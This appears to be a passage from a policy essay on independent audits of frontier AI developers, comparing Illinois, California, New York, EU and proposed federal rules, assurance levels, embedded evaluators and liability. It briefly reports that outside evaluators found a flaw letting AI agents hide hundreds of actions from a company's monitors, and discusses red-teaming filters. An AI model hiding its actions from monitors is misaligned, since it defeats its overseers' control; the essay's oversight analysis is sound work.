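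The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The main dispute is over how far the FRONTIER Act should override state laws. As introduced, the Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in third-party auditing, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. The Act could therefore displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech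 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, including having auditors judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough, but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. This is a bigger concession than backing the Illinois law, because an auditor could fail OpenAI even after finding that it had kept all its promises.

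### The EU's AI Act

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act doesn't require an independent auditor to confirm that they did.

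Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice go further. They commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators don't give an opinion on the company's compliance.

The Commission can also investigate a model itself, by appointing independent experts to evaluate it and demanding access to it, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

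The Act does require a check much like an audit for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. Before selling one, the company must complete a conformity assessment, which confirms that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. But companies that sell hiring software do this assessment themselves. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

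### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Claim checked | Criteria | Access | Who picks the auditor | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The developer substantially complied with the Act and its own framework | The Act's duties and the developer's framework | Materials reasonably necessary, with limits on notes and copies | Developer | Public redacted report. The state can sue over the violation |
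| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | – | – |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 (audits optional) | The company has the controls that state law requires | State law and the company's own standards | Mostly up to the company, since it volunteers | Company, from registered auditors | The report must list fixes, and a court may consider the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer substantially complied with its framework | The framework, which must meet federal minimums | Documents, staff and systems | Developer | Public redacted report. Up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework |
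| FRONTIER Act, verifier's assessment | Safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Benefits must outweigh the risk | Unredacted documents, staff and systems | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer evaluated and reduced systemic risks | The Act and the code of practice | The Commission can demand the model and its source code | Developer for outside evaluators, Commission for its own experts | The Commission can order fixes, withdraw the model or fine the developer |

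### "No such profession exists"

One objection to all these audits is that nobody is qualified to do them. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, write in The Korea Times that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The state has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for AI auditors. The big accounting firms know how to audit companies but not frontier models, and many of the specialist labs that can test models have research ties to the developers they would examine.

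The Malackowskis think the Illinois Act forbids the last arrangement, but it bans only a financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit. An unpaid research partnership might well be legal, though it could still make the auditor reluctant to criticise the developer.

They don't see the lack of an auditing profession as a flaw in the law, and they have a commercial interest in seeing one develop. They cite three precedents. An insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products that were burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade created standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every wagon of grain. Congress passed securities laws in 1933 and 1934 that built up a profession to check companies' accounts.

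These examples are encouraging, but in the Malackowskis' account, someone first finds a way to measure something, and a profession then forms around the measurement. An inspector can grade wheat or see whether a lamp catches fire. Illinois has required AI audits before anyone has agreed how to measure most of what matters. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

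The objection is much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment than against the Illinois audit. An experienced accountant with a good technical adviser could probably confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but nobody has a proven method for deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois also has until 2028, and its developers could hire auditors from California's registry, though Illinois law doesn't require them to.

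### Capture by the companies

Rebecca Kern, a policy correspondent, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. She therefore expects less industry resistance to federal legislation modelled on those laws. Critics of such laws often worry that big companies support regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals.

The thresholds partly address this worry. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes him as saying that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers". A start-up with ten employees doesn't need an audit under any of these laws. But audits have fixed costs, so they would be the greatest burden for companies just above the thresholds. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered in Illinois and 0.025% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

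The thresholds also miss some companies that arguably should be covered, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. A lab that raised billions from investors, trained an extremely capable model and sold nothing would not need an audit in Illinois, because the state's threshold is based on revenue. The federal bill also counts spending, but still requires $50 million in revenue.

The audit criteria are the better evidence of industry influence. Illinois lets each developer write the standard for its own audit, just as Facebook's management wrote the standard for its privacy assessments. This doesn't prove that the companies asked for weak criteria, since legislators had few alternatives when no outside standard for frontier safety existed. But a company can support such an audit knowing that it sets the criteria, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's support is little evidence of how demanding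 the audit will be.

### Cost, secrets and delay

NetChoice, a tech industry group, objected that an earlier draft of the federal bill had an "aggressive auditing regime" that could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The later bill lets developers restrict copying, require confidentiality and redact the public reports. Those protections seem adequate for most documents. Protecting trade secrets is harder when an auditor wants to run experiments on a model's weights, and the bill leaves the details to later regulations and negotiation.

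Schruers argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. For frontier audits, duplication is a more realistic concern than hardship. If five states each required their own audit, a developer might pay five teams to read the same documents. California has told its agency to accept earlier audit work that meets substantially similar requirements. Illinois lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but not by following another state's law.

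None of these laws makes a developer wait for an audit before releasing a model, so they shouldn't delay releases much. The more serious problem is that the audits come late. Under Illinois law, a model released in January 2028 might have several successors before anyone publishes an opinion on how the developer tested it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first verifier with room for clients was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If the bill became law in mid-2027, the first adequacy assessment might not begin until 2029.

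Rules written now could also be out of date by then. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves licensed verifiers to update their methods instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom makes the same argument. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but it doesn't address how much risk is too much. If each verifier also decides what result is good enough, a developer can pick the verifier whose standard suits it.

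## Which audit designs would verify more?

Auditors could verify much more about what a developer did if they worked inside the company for months, had a legal right to its records and didn't depend on it for income. But even the strongest proposed design wouldn't let them promise that a model's safeguards will hold, and parts of that design don't exist yet.

### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal is the scale of AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Each level gives the auditor more access and time than the one below, and relies less on the developer's honesty. The proposal's cost estimates are rough.

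| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with some filters switched off, plus a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Several systems with some internal information, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
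| 3 (high) | Years | Everything, including all weights and training data, with live monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. After three weeks of testing, the auditor might sign a statement that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would catch a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that a level 1 review wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other professions.

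A level 2 auditor relies mostly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its release checklists with what staff say happened, and use statistical tests to check that customers get the model being audited. They could then sign a statement that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and that it had followed its release rules for one deployment. This would expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it would probably miss an entire training run that the company had hidden.

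Level 3 auditors can examine anything, and someone other than the company pays them. They also use compute accounting, comparing the work a company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the records account for 97. A secret training run could then have used at most three units, so the auditor could certify that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size, such as ten units. A company could still defeat this system by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

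Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several independent teams inspect sites at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer insiders bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues were thinking partly of agreements between the US and China. Even these audits might miss a method of cheating that nobody has anticipated.

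They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those whose systems were recently within three months of the best. They consider level 3 at least very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. The tools still missing include reliable compute accounting and cryptographic and hardware methods for proving which model ran where.

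In the sample conclusions, the level 1 auditor reports on what a model can do, the level 2 auditor on whether the company followed its procedure, and the auditors at the top two levels on whether the company hid anything or broke agreed limits on training. None of these auditors certifies that the model is safe. A higher level makes it harder for a company to fool the auditor, but it doesn't define acceptable risk.

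### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November he included embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models in an outline for legislation.

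California is considering something similar, though none of it is law yet. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) raised the idea of on-site verifiers. The resulting recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for mandatory independent testing and verification through training, development and deployment, and for the state instead of the companies to set baseline standards.

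Embedding auditors inside a company mainly helps keep them from checking the wrong thing. A visiting auditor has to know what to ask for, while an embedded one might hear from staff in casual conversation that the riskiest model is one only employees use. During a three-week pilot inside OpenAI, two outside researchers found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

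The terms of an audit matter, and the two companies that have gone furthest offer very different ones. Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, desks and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. This arrangement is better than level 2 in several ways, but the exclusions keep it short of level 3. Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

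OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce gets six weeks and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

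One of Apollo's terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows how much such details can matter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not know what it was.

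Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the main thing Illinois will require auditors to check, and the first job on Amodei's list.

### Inspectors who can demand evidence

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes, but it can't end an inspection by a government inspector with legal powers. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model until they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

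Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. US regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, with a legal right to see their books. There is decent evidence that close supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in districts with larger neighbours. The banks that got more attention held lower-risk loans and coped better with downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

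But examiners inside Wells Fargo had both access and legal power, and still failed to stop a major banking scandal. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2017 the regulator's review found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the gaming of sales incentives. They didn't make the bank investigate properly, and the large fines came only in 2016.

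Supervisors can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The public couldn't have known about them because bank examiners' findings are confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for a bank to be frank with its examiners, but if a regulator inspected AI developers on the same terms, everyone else would have to rely on the regulator.

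An inspection agency also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory government testing before release, under which developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and one team needs six weeks per model. Two teams could test about 17 of the 30 models, and the other 13 would be released untested. The institute still thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

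### Auditors the company doesn't choose

Having a public body choose the auditors would provide some of the advantages of inspectors without requiring a new inspectorate. Random assignment was part of a set of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Anthropic itself has proposed a rating and assignment system to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

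Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator shows why this might be useful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic picked Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and will pay for the work directly. Accenture may do an excellent job, but a harsh report could cost it other business with Anthropic as well as the audit contract. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

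An auditor can become financially dependent on a developer even if it charges no fee. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue for funding that doesn't make assessors depend on the companies. They warn that assessors may also hold shares in a developer or hope to work for one later.

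Having a public body assign auditors would do the most to reduce leniency. It wouldn't help much with bad criteria, such as those Facebook wrote for its own privacy assessments. The body might also sometimes find only one eligible candidate, because only a handful of organisations are qualified and several of them already work inside one developer or another.

### Insiders and false statements

Auditors can miss records they don't know exist, but employees who know about those records can tell them. Whistleblower protection therefore helps most against concealment, the problem that level 1 and 2 audits handle worst. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks. The bill originally also required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

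Legal protection may not be enough to get people to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Auditors will learn much less from interviews if staff are worried about their jobs. A law could name auditors as people whom employees may safely tell, and guarantee interviews without a manager in the room.

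A law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies might be easier to pass than an audit requirement. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that it could win large majorities from both parties. It might need them, because President Trump opposes binding AI rules and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. But somebody has to follow up the tips, as the 700 complaints at Wells Fargo showed.

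Penalties for false statements can discourage a company from lying to its auditor. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's written assurances, such as a statement that it has listed every model in use. A manager who could be personally liable for that statement would probably check it before signing. Fines also have to be large enough to matter to the company, and the Illinois maximum is tiny compared with a big developer's revenue.

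Penalties like those in Illinois for breaking a framework give developers a reason to say less, so they work best when the law also specifies which statements developers must make.

### One claim, two audits

Suppose a developer claims "our safeguards keep this model from giving serious help with an attack", and the attack is a break-in at a hospital's computer network.

Under a yearly document review, the auditor reads the safety report, in which the developer describes the filters and claims they blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in a test in March. A good reviewer can show that an argument in such a report fails even if every fact in it is true. For example, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

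It can't show that the facts are true, or that they are the ones that matter. If each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10% per account, but an attacker who can open ten accounts is back at 63%. A 99% block rate is compatible with all of these. An honest auditor could sign something like this:

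> We read the documents the company gave us. They state that its safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in March. We did not repeat this test or use the model. We reach no conclusion on whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

An auditor might not read the developer's most demanding document. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. A review of the SB 53 framework needn't cover promises that appear only in the company's policy.

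Now suppose a public body assigns the auditors, they have level 4 access, and the law lets them demand any record. They could work as follows:

1. The regulator defines "serious help" as raising a novice's chance of completing a simulated hospital break-in by more than ten percentage points.
2. The auditors switch off the safeguards and give the model to 200 novices, while another 200 work without it. Fifty of the first group succeed and ten of the second, or 25% against 5%. The model can clearly give serious help, so the claim depends entirely on the safeguards.
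3. They list every way of reaching the model, including versions for business customers and for the company's own staff, and use compute accounting to look for any the company left out.
4. They hire 20 experienced hackers, describe the filters to them, and give each a month to get serious help from the model. All 20 fail.
5. They search past conversations for attacks that worked, and check how well the company protects the weights.

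They could then sign a much stronger statement:

> From March to August, 20 skilled testers each had a month to try to get more help from the model than the regulator's limit allows. None succeeded through any route we identified. We found no sign of hidden versions of the model, successful misuse or stolen weights. This opinion lapses if the model or its safeguards change.

That is still weaker than the original claim. Even with 20 failures out of 20, the usual 95% confidence bound allows for up to 14% of equally skilled people to succeed in the same time. Real attackers may be more skilled or more patient, and someone may invent a new technique after the audit. But if one of the 20 had succeeded, the auditors could have signed a statement that the claim was false, and the developer would have known to fix a vulnerability that the document reviewer had no chance of finding.

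### What stronger audits cost

The direct cost is small for a frontier developer, even at several million dollars a year. Finding people is harder than raising money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months but has only six people inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow processes established over decades.

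Evaluators already use AI to review material. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The model the researchers used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. If auditors have to rely on the developer's own model to read the developer's records, they should at least recheck a sample by hand.

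Every extra person with access also increases the risk of a leak. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. As well as keeping evaluators on their premises, developers have discussed having staff watch them work and barring them from serving two companies at once, according to Reuters. Watching evaluators would discourage the frank conversations that make embedding them worthwhile. Limiting them to one company makes the shortage of experts worse, since five developers would need five separate teams.

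Audits also take up developers' staff time. The auditor mostly needs the few people who run the safety tests, and they are busiest just before a release. The total time is little for a company with thousands of staff, since interviewing 100 employees for two hours each takes 200 hours.

Delay is a bigger problem for level 2 audits because they take months, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the schedule to how fast things change, with a governance review once or twice a year, a further review whenever the company releases a model or has a serious incident, and automated monitoring of everything that changes from week to week. A resident audit team could start work during training, so the developer wouldn't have to hold back the finished model for as long.

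False confidence is the easiest risk to overlook. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. A level 1 audit is better than no audit if readers treat it as three weeks of testing, but it could be worse if a hospital or a regulator treats it as proof of safety and stops asking questions.

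### Liability or direct rules instead?

Some politicians would rather focus on measures other than audits. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, responded to Amodei's September plan by calling for civil and criminal liability and a ban on self-improving AI, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

There is a good case for liability. Nobody has to define "serious help" in advance, because a court can look at the harm that happened. The developer knows its model better than any auditor will, and if it has to pay for the damage, it has a reason to look for problems outsiders can't see. It also can't avoid paying by hiring a friendly auditor.

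The best reply is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the most the developer can lose is $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. A $10 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost twice what it saved the company in expectation. Victims would also need evidence of what the developer knew. Much of that evidence would be in the developer's own files, and it might be missing unless an auditor had made the developer keep proper records. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much else in the plan, strongly agrees.

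Insurance could combine the two approaches. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs, after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865, founded an association that inspected and insured boilers, the forerunner of today's TÜV testing companies. An inspector that also has to pay for explosions has a strong reason to be strict. This would be harder to set up for AI catastrophes, which, unlike boiler explosions, haven't happened often enough for insurers to work out a price.

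Direct rules can give auditors something definite to check. A ban on self-improving AI would still need auditors to look for secret training runs, but other rules would be much easier to verify. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, and an auditor could check that largely from dated logs. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn its models off. An auditor could test that claim by ordering a shutdown without warning and timing it.
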